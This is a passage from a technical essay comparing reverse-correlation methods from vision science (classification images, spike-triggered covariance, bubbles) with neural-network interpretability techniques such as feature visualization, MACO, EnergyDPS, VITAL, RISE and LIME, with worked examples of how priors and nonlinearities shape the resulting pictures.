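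The boost wasn't enough for newer image classifiers such as vision transformers. When Fel and colleagues used these coordinates on one, the pictures still contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Their method, MACO, divides each Fourier coefficient into a magnitude, which sets how strong the stripes are, and a phase, which sets where they fall. It fixes each magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and optimizes only the phases, partly because people recognize objects mainly by phase.

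For a linear unit, we can work out what MACO returns if we leave aside the random crops and noise that it also uses. The score is a sum over frequencies,

Σₖ rₖ |Wₖ| cos(φₖ − θₖ)

where the first symbol means a sum, rₖ is the fixed magnitude, φₖ is the phase to choose, and |Wₖ| and θₖ are the template's own magnitude and phase. The score is highest when every φₖ equals θₖ. The picture thus has the template's phases and the average photograph's magnitudes.

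Suppose one unit is tuned to a sharp edge and another to the same edge after a Gaussian blur. The blur reduces the high-frequency magnitudes but does not change the phases, so MACO returns the same picture for both units. If a unit does not respond to some frequency, that frequency still appears in the picture at its full natural magnitude, with its initial phase.

Real networks aren't linear, but they also show a trade-off between the prior and the activation. Fel and colleagues tested this on FlexiViT, another vision transformer. Removing the random crops and the added noise raised the score for the chosen class from 5.05 to 11.7, but made the pictures less like photographs on a standard measure of realism.

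Six other classifiers recognized the intended class in 64–96% of the MACO pictures made for FlexiViT, compared with 25–61% of those made in the older coordinates. People also predicted a network's responses better from MACO pictures. The agreement among classifiers shows that the pictures contain features many networks share, but it is weaker evidence about anything peculiar to FlexiViT, which is often what we want to find. Fel and colleagues accept that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal features a network has learned by mistake.

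### Uncorrelated noise can still give the wrong template

Whitening corrects for correlations, but even uncorrelated noise can bias the average. For example, suppose a unit responds when the weighted sum of two pixels, with weights (2, 1), exceeds a threshold. If the experimenter sets each pixel to +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, the four possible images are equally likely.

| Image | Weighted sum | Response at threshold 0 | Response at threshold 2 |
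|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | yes | yes |
| (1, −1) | 1 | yes | no |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | no | no |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | no | no |

At threshold 0, the average of the "yes" images is (1, 0), and the second pixel seems irrelevant. At threshold 2, only the image (1, 1) gets a "yes", so the average is (1, 1), and the pixels seem equally important. Neither average has the template's true ratio of two to one, and only the threshold changed between the two cases. With Gaussian noise, the average would point along (2, 1) at both thresholds.

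Chichilnisky's symmetry argument fails when each pixel is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss, because it needs each image and its mirror image to be equally likely. For example, the mirror image of (1, 1) across the line through (2, 1) is (1.4, 0.2), which never occurs with such pixels. Chichilnisky therefore assumes that any two stimuli of equal magnitude have equal probability. White Gaussian noise meets this condition, and correlated Gaussian noise meets it after whitening. Whitening doesn't help with coin-toss pixels because they are already white.

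When the noise doesn't meet the condition, collecting more data generally doesn't remove the bias. Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, derived exact rates at which the spike-triggered average approaches its limit and examined when that limit is the correct template. Natural images don't usually meet the conditions, because their pixels are correlated and their edges and flat regions make them far from Gaussian even after whitening.

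Coin-toss noise often distorts the estimate only slightly. The average response-weighted value at a pixel is half the difference between the probability of "yes" when that pixel is bright and when it is dark. If the observer combines many pixels with similar weights, the weighted sum of the other pixels nearly follows a bell curve, and this difference is nearly proportional to the pixel's weight. The distortion is large in the two-pixel example because one pixel dominates. In a network, we can avoid the problem by recording a linear unit's weighted sum before the threshold. The covariance of that sum with white noise is exactly proportional to w, whatever the shape of the noise distribution.

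### What a base image builds in

Studies of how people judge faces depend heavily on the choice of stimuli. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) describes the usual procedure. On each trial, the participant sees two versions of a base face, one with a noise pattern added and the other with the inverse of that pattern, and picks the one that looks, say, more trustworthy. The result is the average of the chosen images. Earlier experiments with noise alone needed thousands of trials per person. Adding the noise to a blurred base face reduced this to several hundred.

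A classification image is an average slope of the participant's responses around the base image x₀, so changing the base face can change the result even if the participant's idea of a trustworthy face stays the same. If the base face has a closed mouth and the noise is too weak to open it, the experiment can't show whether the participant trusts a toothy smile. Compton and colleagues describe a base image as assumed knowledge about the answer, which saves trials if it is right but biases the estimate if it is wrong.

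The finished picture also contains the base face. If a participant chose at random, the noise would cancel and the average would still look like a face. Only the difference between the average and the base reflects the participant's choices.

The noise usually has structure. One widely used kind sums small patches of stripes in six orientations, two phases and five sizes. The patches occupy 341 positions across the five sizes, which makes 12 × 341 = 4,092 random contrasts, whereas a 512 by 512 pixel picture has 262,144 values. The earlier formula requires πd/2 trials for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, so the stripes reduce the number of trials needed from about 412,000 to 6,400. But any part of the template that the stripes can't form disappears. Whitening can't restore it, because Σ has no inverse when some patterns never occur. Borji and Lin have also applied structured noise to digit classifiers.

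Several hundred trials is still far fewer than 6,400. With 500 trials, an ideal observer who used all 4,092 contrasts equally would produce a picture with a cosine similarity of only about 0.27 to the true template. Real participants presumably rely on far fewer features, which makes their templates easier to recover, but a single person's picture from so few trials still calls for caution.

Albohn and colleagues propose replacing pixel noise with StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic photograph of a face. This makes the results sharp, but the generator is an image prior and affects them in the same way as the Fourier coordinates. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the list. For small steps, moving the numbers in the direction that raises the response changes the image by J Jᵀ w. If the generator tends to change the jaw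 and the smile together, both will change in the picture, even for a participant who cares only about the smile.

Comparisons between people are safer, because everyone gets the same generator. Albohn and colleagues found that pictures of masculine and feminine faces varied much less from one participant to another than pictures of trustworthy faces did, a difference the generator alone can't explain. This matches their separate rating study of 99 people, in which shared taste accounted for about 60% of the reliable variance in judgments of masculinity and femininity but less than 4% for trustworthiness.

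### Averages and maxima as two ends of one scale

We can treat an image prior as a probability distribution p(x), which gives natural-looking images high probability and static very low probability. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask how a unit's activation s(x) should change this distribution. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they pick the one closest to p. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

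q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and β sets how strongly the activation counts. At β = 0, q is just the original distribution. As β rises, images that excite the unit become more likely.

This formula connects reverse correlation to feature visualization. When β is small, exp(βs) is approximately 1 + βs. Substituting this and keeping only the terms proportional to β gives the shift in the average image:

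E_q[x] − E_p[x] ≈ β cov(x, s(x))

Reverse correlation measures the covariance on the right, taken over images drawn from p. If p is white Gaussian noise around a base image, this covariance is σ² times the average slope. If p is a collection of photographs, the covariance includes the correlations found in photographs. For a linear unit and a Gaussian p, the shift is exactly βΣw at every β.

When β is very large, q puts nearly all its weight on the images with the highest activation. In a finite collection of photographs, only the photograph with the highest activation remains. If p covers a bounded range of images continuously, q concentrates near the maximum that feature visualization searches for. The two methods would therefore lie at opposite ends of one scale if they used the same p. They almost never do, because reverse correlation typically uses noise and feature visualization typically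 uses some version of natural images.

Zhou and colleagues use the same framework to criticize current methods. An optimizer that maximizes s(x) − λR(x), where R is a penalty on unnatural images, finds the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as a prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)), whether or not anyone would choose it deliberately. For example, a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels favors overly smooth images.

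The most probable image under a distribution can also be very untypical of it. Under white Gaussian noise with mean zero, the most probable image is plain grey. Yet for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical noise field lies about 388σ from plain grey, and practically none come close to it. Likewise, an image that maximizes activation plus naturalness can be unlike anything the prior would normally produce.

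Selecting the photographs that excite a unit most has other biases. If we accept every photograph that activates the unit above some cutoff, most will be only just above it, because higher activations are rarer. If activations follow a bell curve, 83% of the images more than three standard deviations above the mean are less than three and a half above it. Looking at only the top few photographs avoids this, but then we are judging everything the unit responds to from a few extreme cases.

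A cutoff also makes the selection sensitive to the cutoff's exact value. In a two-dimensional simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared a cutoff with the weighting above at the same average activation. At the highest level tested, a small change in the target level changed the cutoff's distribution about twice as much as the weighting's. They also prove that the KL divergence between the distributions produced by two cutoffs can be infinite, however close the cutoffs are. The simulation is more informative than this proof, because newly excluding even a tiny share of images is enough to make the divergence infinite.

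### A test on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues draw images from their distribution using a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, also pushes the image towards higher activation. They tested it on DINOv3, a vision model, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a few active features from a large learned set.

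The table compares EnergyDPS on 100 random features with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a prompt that makes a text-to-image model produce images that excite the feature. All three were tuned to reach activations similar to those of the top four photographs. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. The last column shows how clearly four human raters saw a shared concept in each set of four images.

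| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

The quality scores are weak evidence here, because diffusion models are built to produce good-looking images. Human raters found DiffExplainer's images no clearer than MACO's, even though DiffExplainer also uses a diffusion model and nearly matched EnergyDPS on NRQM. This suggests that realism alone didn't produce EnergyDPS's higher rating. But the raters only judged whether the images shared a clear concept. They didn't test whether that concept predicted the feature's response to new images, so a wrong interpretation could still have scored well.

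In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues steered images towards a text prompt as well as high activation, using CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Across four images for the same feature, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the CLIP score rose from about 4 to 41 and the images looked qualitatively different. Many different images can therefore produce a high activation, and which one appears depends on something besides the feature. In EnergyDPS, it depends on the diffusion model, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

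### Pictures that depend on the chosen examples

Some methods get their prior from a small set of examples. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations produced by 50 reference photographs instead of maximizing activation. For each channel in several layers, it sorts the activations across each photograph from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists over the photographs. It then adjusts a random image until the image's own sorted activations match these averages. This discourages the excessive repetition of eyes or feathers that maximization often produces, because real photographs don't contain such repetition.

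For a class output such as "goose", VITAL's references are random training photographs with that label. The standard version matches only earlier layers and doesn't use the output's own weights. Swapping the final weights for "goose" and "zebra" would therefore make the network confuse the two animals but leave the VITAL picture for "goose" unchanged. The picture shows how earlier layers respond to photographs of geese, which is closer to a pattern than to a filter.

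For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues choose the image patches that excite the unit most and weight each earlier activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so the picture again depends on the unit's own computation. When they tried the same weighting on the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture kept the cap and its coloring but lost other parts of the mushroom. They describe a trade-off between how recognizable a picture is to people and how faithfully it reflects the network's computation.

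A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, assigned the intended class to 99.9% of its VITAL pictures and 29.4% of its MACO pictures. CLIP did so for 66.6% and 12.9%. VITAL has a built-in advantage on both tests because its references come from the intended class. A comparison over 90 inner units is more informative because it measures how strongly each picture activates the unit. When paired with one of the 50 photographs that activate a unit most, the VITAL picture activated the unit more strongly about 56% of the time, and the MACO picture only 26% of the time. MACO tries to maximize activation, so its constraints are presumably why its pictures usually activated a unit less than those photographs did.

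Interpretations of language models also depend on the examples used. Researchers often interpret a unit by reading the passages that activate it most, and the collection of text they search acts as p(x). Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to legal contracts and to recipes, but the collection contains 100 times as many contracts. About 82% of the time, the top 20 passages will all be contracts, and the unit will seem to respond only to contracts.

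Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported a real case of this in the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The sentences from one dataset that most activated a neuron often seemed to share a simple concept, but sentences from another dataset suggested a different concept for the same neuron. The same happened for directions that combined many neurons. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to each dataset covering only a small share of possible English sentences. They recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

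Features from sparse autoencoders have the same problem, since people usually label them from the passages that activate them most. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) instead describes features by how they change the model's output. These descriptions predicted a feature's effect on the output better than descriptions based on activating text, and combining the two worked best. The output-based descriptions also led to inputs that activated some features previously thought to be "dead" because no text in the original collection had activated them.

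## What does one picture miss when the observer is nonlinear?

Even with perfectly white noise, unlimited trials and no image prior, observers that work in different ways can produce the same picture. For example, suppose three hypothetical units each receive two pixels, a and b, as input. The first outputs their mean, (a + b)/2. The second outputs the larger value, max(a, b), so one bright pixel is enough to excite it. The third outputs the smaller value, min(a, b), so both pixels must be bright to excite it.

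Under independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, reverse correlation gives all three units the picture (1/2, 1/2), because it measures the average gradient. The mean has the gradient (1/2, 1/2) everywhere. The maximum has the gradient (1, 0) when a is larger and (0, 1) when b is larger, and each happens half the time. The minimum has the same two gradients with the cases swapped. More trials won't separate the units. Recording "yes" or "no" instead of the activation won't either, because swapping the two pixels doesn't change any unit's activation.

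Feature visualization distinguishes the maximum unit from the mean and minimum units, but not those two from each other. Among two-pixel images of magnitude 1, the maximum unit responds most strongly to a single bright pixel, (1, 0) or (0, 1), while the mean and minimum units both respond most strongly to (0.71, 0.71).

To separate all three, we can relate the activation to the product of the pixels, ab. The larger of two numbers is their mean plus half the gap between them:

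max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The larger of the two pixels is their mean plus half the gap between them, and the smaller is the mean minus half the gap. The gap tends to be wide when the pixels have opposite signs, so that their product ab is negative. The larger pixel therefore has a negative covariance with ab, exactly −1/(2√π), or about −0.28. The covariance is about +0.28 for the smaller pixel and 0 for the mean.

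The table adds a fourth unit, (a + b)²/2, which squares a weighted sum. This unit responds equally to a pattern and its negative, so its reverse correlation picture is blank.

| Unit | Reverse correlation | Image with highest activation | Image with lowest activation | Covariance with ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, −0.71) | 0 |
| Maximum | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (−0.71, −0.71) | −0.28 |
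| Minimum | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 0) or (0, −1) | 0.28 |
| Square | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) or its negative | (0.71, −0.71) or its negative | 1 |

Images that produce the lowest activation are easy to generate, since the optimizer only has to reverse the sign of its steps. Here they distinguish taking the minimum from taking the mean, which images that produce the highest activation cannot do. Olah and colleagues also optimized for a unit's lowest activation in *Feature Visualization*, but most published pictures show only the highest.

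### Looking at the spread instead of the average

Relating responses to products of pixels is a second-order analysis. Second-order kernels, which assign a weight to each pair of pixels, are among the tools for nonlinear observers in Murray's review. Physiologists use a version called spike-triggered covariance, which Schwartz and colleagues set out roughly as follows:

1. Show the neuron Gaussian white noise and compute the spike-triggered average, A.
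2. Subtract A from each of the N stimuli sₙ that preceded a spike, and compute their covariance matrix, C = 1/(N − 1) Σ (sₙ − A)(sₙ − A)ᵀ.
3. For any pattern u of magnitude 1, compute uᵀCu. This is the variance of the stimuli along u, and it can be compared with the variance of all the noise the experimenter showed.
4. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the perpendicular axes of the cloud of stimuli. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis.
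5. Keep the axes whose variance clearly differs from that of the original noise, and measure how the firing rate depends on the stimulus along all of them together.

Strong patterns of either sign usually excite the neuron along an axis with extra variance and suppress it along an axis with reduced variance. If the variance hasn't changed, the axis probably doesn't matter.

If a neuron fires with a probability proportional to the squaring unit's output, stimuli with a + b near zero almost never precede a spike. The stimuli that do precede spikes are therefore more spread out along (1, 1) than the original noise. Their covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with variance 3, and (1, −1), with variance 1. The noise had a variance of 1 in every direction, so the analysis correctly picks out (1, 1) even though the average was blank.

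Neurons of this kind are common in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to a striped pattern when the light and dark bars fall in the right places, while a complex cell responds to stripes of the right orientation almost wherever the bars fall. The standard "energy model" of a complex cell adds the squared outputs of two striped filters that are a quarter of a cycle apart. If such a cell fires in proportion to that sum, the stimulus variance before a spike doubles along both filters and every mixture of the two, so the data identify a plane of patterns but not which two filters the cell uses. Feature visualization would return one set of stripes from that plane, with the position of the bars depending on the starting image.

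Spike-triggered covariance finds the relevant axes and, as Schwartz and colleagues explain, lets the experimenter fit almost any nonlinear function of them, including one in which some filters divide the output of others. The neuron therefore doesn't have to square anything. The method needs Gaussian noise, a stricter condition than for the spike-triggered average, which needs only noise that favors no direction. If every stimulus had the same magnitude, for example, extra variance along one axis would reduce the variance along others, and patterns that the neuron ignores would look suppressive.

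The size of the covariance matrix is a more practical obstacle. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 307,720 distinct variances and covariances, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion. Experimenters therefore tend to use simple stimuli such as rows of flickering bars.

With a network, we can get the same information from fewer samples by recording the gradient at each noisy image and computing its covariance with the noise. For Gaussian noise, this gives the average curvature of the activation, just as the covariance between the noise and the activation gives the average slope. Averaging second derivatives computed by software doesn't work for networks built from rectifiers, because their activation is made of linear pieces and all the curvature is at the boundaries between them. For example, the maximum unit has a second derivative of zero everywhere except on the line a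 = b, so averaging the values that the software returns would give zero. The covariance between noise and gradient gives the correct values, 0.28 and −0.28.

The axes also don't show how strongly the neuron responds to them in other images. In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) found each cortical neuron's features from its responses to natural images, using either the average or the covariance, then measured its sensitivity to those features in natural images and in random stimuli. Simple cells were about equally sensitive in both, but complex cells were markedly more sensitive in natural images, so a complex cell's response to a feature depends on what else is in the picture.

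### When the observer isn't sure where to look

Ahumada attributed the blur in the vernier classification image to uncertainty about position. To see how this blur arises, suppose an observer looks for a thin bright line with darker surroundings, using a template with weights (−1, 2, −1). The line could be at any of three neighboring positions, so the observer applies the template at all three and uses the highest result.

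At each noisy image, the gradient is the template at whichever position won. Over white noise of equal variance at every pixel, the middle position wins 38% of the time and the outer ones 31% each. The average is

(−0.31, 0.23, 0.15, 0.23, −0.31)

which looks like the template of someone searching for a broad, faint bar with a dip in the middle. The observer has no such template at any position.

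Adding a strong signal fixes this. If the experimenter adds a line five times as bright as the noise's standard deviation at the middle position, the middle template wins more than 99.9% of the time, and the average gradient is almost exactly (−1, 2, −1). Tjan and Nandy developed this idea for human observers in *Classification Images with Uncertainty* (2006). A person sees such a line nearly every time, so the information comes from the rare errors. For someone to miss a line at a fixed position, the noise has to cancel it there, so the average noise on those trials resembles the template with its sign reversed, plus a faint contribution from the other positions. Tjan and Nandy advise against adding this average to those from the other bins, as Ahumada's formula does, because that would bring the blur back. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, a later study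 of how people find targets, describes the approach as working well for several kinds of detection and discrimination.

Even slight uncertainty about a target's position can greatly affect detection. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* measured how precisely people can locate a target and gave a template-matching model the same uncertainty, about 2 minutes of arc in either direction (about a fifteenth of the full moon's width). The model then needed about ten times as much contrast to detect a target. With almost no adjustable parameters, the uncertainty also explained why people's detection depends so unevenly on how closely the background resembles the target.

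Many image classifiers keep only the highest response in each small neighborhood, so by design their units often respond to a pattern at any of several nearby positions. For a unit that takes the maximum over three positions, feature visualization, unlike reverse correlation, returns a sharp (−1, 2, −1) at one of them. This shows the template clearly but does not show that the unit tolerates shifts.

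The optimizer can also add blur that the unit doesn't have. The random shifts that Olah and colleagues used favor patterns that still work when moved. Take a linear unit with the template (−1, 2, −1) at one fixed position, and let the image shift by −1, 0 or +1 pixels with equal probability. On average, plain gradient ascent then moves the image along

(−0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33, −0.33)

The pixel with the largest weight gets nothing. So a soft, spread-out picture may come from a position-tolerant unit or from the optimizer's settings. Rerunning the optimization without the shifts, or recording the unit's activation with a pattern at each position in the image, would show which.

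### Four views of one human template

*The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* (Neri, 2015) tests how badly people violate the assumption of a single template, using an experiment designed to favor that assumption. The target was a small patch of vertical stripes with faded edges. On each trial, the observer saw two noisy displays of 80 milliseconds each and chose the one with the target. Clean copies of the target stayed above and below the noisy patch as a reminder, and the observer was told after every answer whether it was right.

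The target never changed, but the noise took four forms, mixed at random from trial to trial:

- Pixel noise gave every pixel its own random brightness.
- Line noise gave every column of pixels its own brightness.
- Orientation noise added 12 striped patches at different angles, each with a random contrast.
- Frequency noise added 12 patches with stripes of different widths, each with a random contrast.

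Ten people did the detection task, with about 3,300 trials per person for each kind of noise. Five of them also distinguished vertical from horizontal stripes, but only with pixel and orientation noise. Including a later variant and repeated trials, the experiment had 269,700 trials.

When Neri analyzed each kind of noise separately, people looked like template matchers. A linear observer should give the same classification image whether or not the target was in the display, because its weights don't depend on the image. Tjan and Nandy's work implies that an observer uncertain about position would give different ones. Neri found no measurable difference between the target-present and target-absent images. Second-order analysis also found nothing, as expected for a template matcher. For pixel noise, though, the second-order matrix was too large to estimate, so Neri used only the variances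 of single pixels. That test would miss a unit that computes the product ab, because all the unit's second-order structure is in the covariance between the two pixels.

Neri also checked how well a template matcher predicted individual answers. Internal noise limits how well any model can do this. If someone repeats 75% of their answers when they see the same displays again, the best possible model would match between 75% and 85% of that person's answers, depending on the kind of internal noise. The template matcher's agreement was around the middle of this range. The one small discrepancy was that people performed slightly better overall than their estimated templates predicted.

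When Neri compared the pictures, their horizontal structure didn't match. In pixel noise, the template had vertical stripes and no measurable horizontal structure. In orientation noise, vertical stripes had a large positive weight and horizontal stripes had an equally large negative one. A linear template with no horizontal structure can't produce that negative weight, whatever nonlinear function follows it. A second model, which squared the match to vertical stripes and subtracted the squared match to horizontal ones, reproduced the results for orientation noise but predicted a nearly blank picture for pixel noise.

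Neri got a much better fit from gain control, in which one signal divides another. If v is the match between the display and the vertical target, and h is its match to the same stripes turned horizontal, the response is

r = v / √(v² + h²)

This model has no adjustable parameters, but it accounted for 94% of the variance in the group's average results for line, orientation and frequency noise. The figure for pixel noise was only 27%, which Neri attributes mainly to measurement error in such a detailed picture. The model also passed the tests for template matching, even though it isn't a template matcher. Passing those tests with a single kind of noise is therefore weak evidence that an observer has one template.

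The formula for r suggests why the pictures disagree. The slope of r with respect to h is −vh/(v² + h²)^(3/2), so its sign depends on the sign of h. In pixel noise, h is positive as often as negative, so the slopes cancel and horizontal structure drops out of the average. In Neri's orientation noise, each patch had an average contrast of about 3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7%. That keeps h positive, so extra horizontal contrast nearly always lowers the response. When v and h are equal, as they are on average in displays without the target, the slopes of r with respect to v and h are equal and opposite. This calculation from Neri's model isn't part of the published analysis, but it matches the equal peak and trough that Neri measured.

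A small change to the display made even the separate views look nonlinear. Neri repeated the task of telling vertical from horizontal stripes with six people, adding clean copies of the horizontal patch on either side. The classification images from trials with and without the target now differed, and the two tests for nonlinearity, which had found nothing before, gave clearly positive, strongly correlated results (r = 0.77). Horizontal structure appeared in the pixel-noise images of all five newcomers, but not in that of the one person who had practiced the earlier version. The gain-control model, even when extended to two units, could not reproduce the difference between trials with and without the target, so it is incomplete.

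Other work also suggests that human detection involves division. *Effects of target-amplitude and background-contrast uncertainty predicted by a normalized template-matching observer* studied people who did not know in advance how strong the target or the background contrast would be. Its title indicates that a template matcher with normalized output could predict their performance.

### Is it enough to be linear nearby?

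A single classification image can still be a correct local description of a very nonlinear observer, because almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a small enough range of images. Neri more or less accepts this and compares human vision to a curved pipe that looks straight from each of several directions.

For the maximum unit from the start of this section, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 around the base image (1, 0) almost never makes b larger than a, so reverse correlation gives (1, 0). Around (0, 1) it gives (0, 1). Each picture predicts the unit's responses nearly perfectly near its own base image but fails completely near the other. Around grey, no noise is weak enough to make the unit linear, because the crease runs through that point. The picture there is (1/2, 1/2) at every noise level.

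Neri objects that the human experiment didn't vary the target, so people presumably used the same process throughout. That is fair about the task, but the orientation noise also added a constant amount of every orientation to the display, so the template measured with it reflects the observer's slope around a different average image. In the gain-control model, this difference is enough to change the template. I think the results therefore fit the local-linearity reply quite well, but they also show how narrowly it applies, because a template measured in one kind of noise didn't carry over to another, even with the same target and the same people.

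Making the disturbance smaller doesn't reliably help with people either. Neri (2018), in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, collected 614,050 trials in which people judged the brightness of the middle bar in a row of 13 noisy bars. The noise's standard deviation ranged from about 1% to 8% of the background brightness, and the signal grew in proportion. People were surprisingly linear at high contrast and markedly nonlinear at low contrast, the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply linear near a grey screen. Their templates also became sharper as the contrast fell, although many theories predict they should broaden. Neri explains this with a mixture of units like simple and complex cells, where gain control shifts the balance between them as contrast changes.

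### Several pictures for one unit

Interpretability researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, such as the one Olah and colleagues found that responds to animal faces and car bodies. How such a unit combines its features determines what a single picture shows. Suppose a unit has two perpendicular, equally strong templates, one for cat faces and one for cars. If the unit takes the higher of the two matches, feature visualization shows either a cat or a car. If it adds the two matches after replacing negative values with zero, the best image is a blend of both, with an activation of 1.41 compared with 1 for a cat alone. That blend may not look like anything in the photographs the unit processes. Reverse correlation gives an equal blend in both cases.

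If the unit outputs the higher of its cat and car matches, and its car template is 10% stronger, the image that excites it most contains only the car. Gradient ascent in the plane of the two templates still reaches the cat from half of all random starts, so it is worth running the optimization many times. In a deep network, however, random starts may not reach every feature.

Olah and colleagues got the varied pictures of their dog-head unit by optimizing several images at once, with a diversity term that penalized the images for resembling each other. They measured resemblance by which channels in a layer were active together, a method borrowed from software that copies artistic styles. They also warned that the diversity term can introduce irrelevant details or divide a feature in unnatural ways.

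That can easily happen with a linear unit. If we optimize two images of magnitude 1 for a unit with a single template of magnitude 1, and subtract a penalty of λ times the cosine of the angle between the images, both images equal the template up to λ = 0.5. Above 0.5, each image moves away from the template until the cosine of its angle to the template is 1/(2λ). At λ = 0.6, each image still reaches 83% of the maximum activation, but the cosine between them is only 0.39. Someone who saw two such different images excite the unit strongly could easily conclude that it has two features, when it has only one and the penalty caused the difference between the images.

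A quick check is to average the two images, rescale the result to the original magnitude and measure the activation. For the linear unit, the activation rises to the maximum because the irrelevant parts cancel. For the unit that takes the higher of two equally strong matches, averaging the cat and the car lowers the activation from 1 to 0.71, which suggests two real alternatives. For the energy model of a complex cell, averaging two of its preferred patterns a quarter of a cycle apart leaves the activation unchanged, as expected of an invariance. The check isn't conclusive, because the activation also rises for a unit that adds its features, and in a deep network superimposing two pictures may lower the activation just because the result looks unnatural.

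In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune collected the training photographs that most excited a unit, grouped similar ones into clusters, and started a separate optimization from the average of each cluster. One example is a unit for the class "grocery store", which should respond to both shopfronts and rows of produce. This method is less likely than a diversity term to invent facets, because it doesn't force the results to differ. If the unit is linear and the image's magnitude is fixed, every start leads to the same template as long as the optimizer runs long enough. If it stops early, some of the starting image remains and may look like a facet. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters, and a feature missing from the photographs won't get a cluster.

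Each of these methods finds more images that strongly activate the unit, but none measures how the activation changes between those images. Geirhos and colleagues proved that we can infer very little about a unit's other responses from its maximum unless we already know a good deal about the unit. The distribution that Zhou and colleagues proposed comes closer, because one can draw many images from it at any average activation, and their text-steered images showed some of the ways an image can vary while the unit stays active. To find out which differences don't affect the unit, one would still have to change them one at a time and record the response.

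## What do masking methods recover, and do masks change what is measured?

A direct way to find out which parts of an image matter is to hide some and record what happens. In 2001 Gosselin and Schyns introduced bubbles, a version of this method for human observers. The observer sees an image through a few randomly placed holes, and the experimenter works out which holes helped.

Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, used it to study faces. Forty-five students learned ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. One group then named the faces, another judged their gender, and the third judged whether they were expressive. The procedure was as follows:

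1. Split the face into six bands of detail, from coarse to fine, and keep the coarsest as a constant background.
2. Cover each of the other bands with a grey mask that has soft-edged round holes, the bubbles, at random positions. Finer bands get smaller holes and more of them.
3. Add up whatever shows through, display the result and record whether the answer is correct.
4. Adjust the number of bubbles to keep people at about 75% correct.
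5. At each location, add up the masks from correct trials and divide by the sum of the masks from all trials.

The result at each location is roughly the proportion of correct answers when that location was visible. It is about 0.75 where visibility made no difference and higher where it helped. People needed an average of 33 bubbles to name a face, 20 to judge gender and 15 to judge expression. In the finest band, they relied on the eyes, mouth and chin to name a face, the eye on the left of the image to judge gender, and the mouth to judge expression. A computer program that matched the visible fragments to stored pictures relied on partly different regions, so people's maps don't just show where the faces differ most.

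### The same calculation for a network

The simplest counterpart for a network is an occlusion map. It covers one patch of an image at a time and records how far the score for a class falls. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts at once, in random combinations. If I is the image, M a random mask and f the network's score, the importance of pixel i is

S(i) = E[f(I ∘ M) M(i)] / E[M(i)]

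where ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For masks that either show or hide each pixel, this is the average score when pixel i is visible, which is also how *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes it in a survey of methods that remove features. If we replace the score with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, we get the bubbles formula. The main difference is that a bubbles experiment pools trials from several images, while RISE explains one.

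LIME, which appeared earlier in a version that uses continuous noise, divides a photograph into patches of similar color and switches them on and off at random. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches were on, giving more weight to images with fewer patches missing. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out what this converges to. Without the extra weighting, the coefficient for a patch is

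2 (E[f | patch visible] − E[f])

The first term is the RISE value for that patch. So with the same patches, the same fill and a 50% chance of hiding each patch, LIME and RISE rank the patches in the same order.

### Template times signal

Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, asked what the bubbles method recovers from a linear observer with template T who has to tell image X from image Y. Their derivation treats the mask as a field of random dots, N, blurred by the shape of a bubble, b. When the observer sees X through this mask, the weighted sum is T·(X ∘ (b ∗ N)), where ∗ stands for blurring. If the bubble is symmetric, we can move the blur to the other side:

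T·(X ∘ (b ∗ N)) = (b ∗ (T ∘ X))·N

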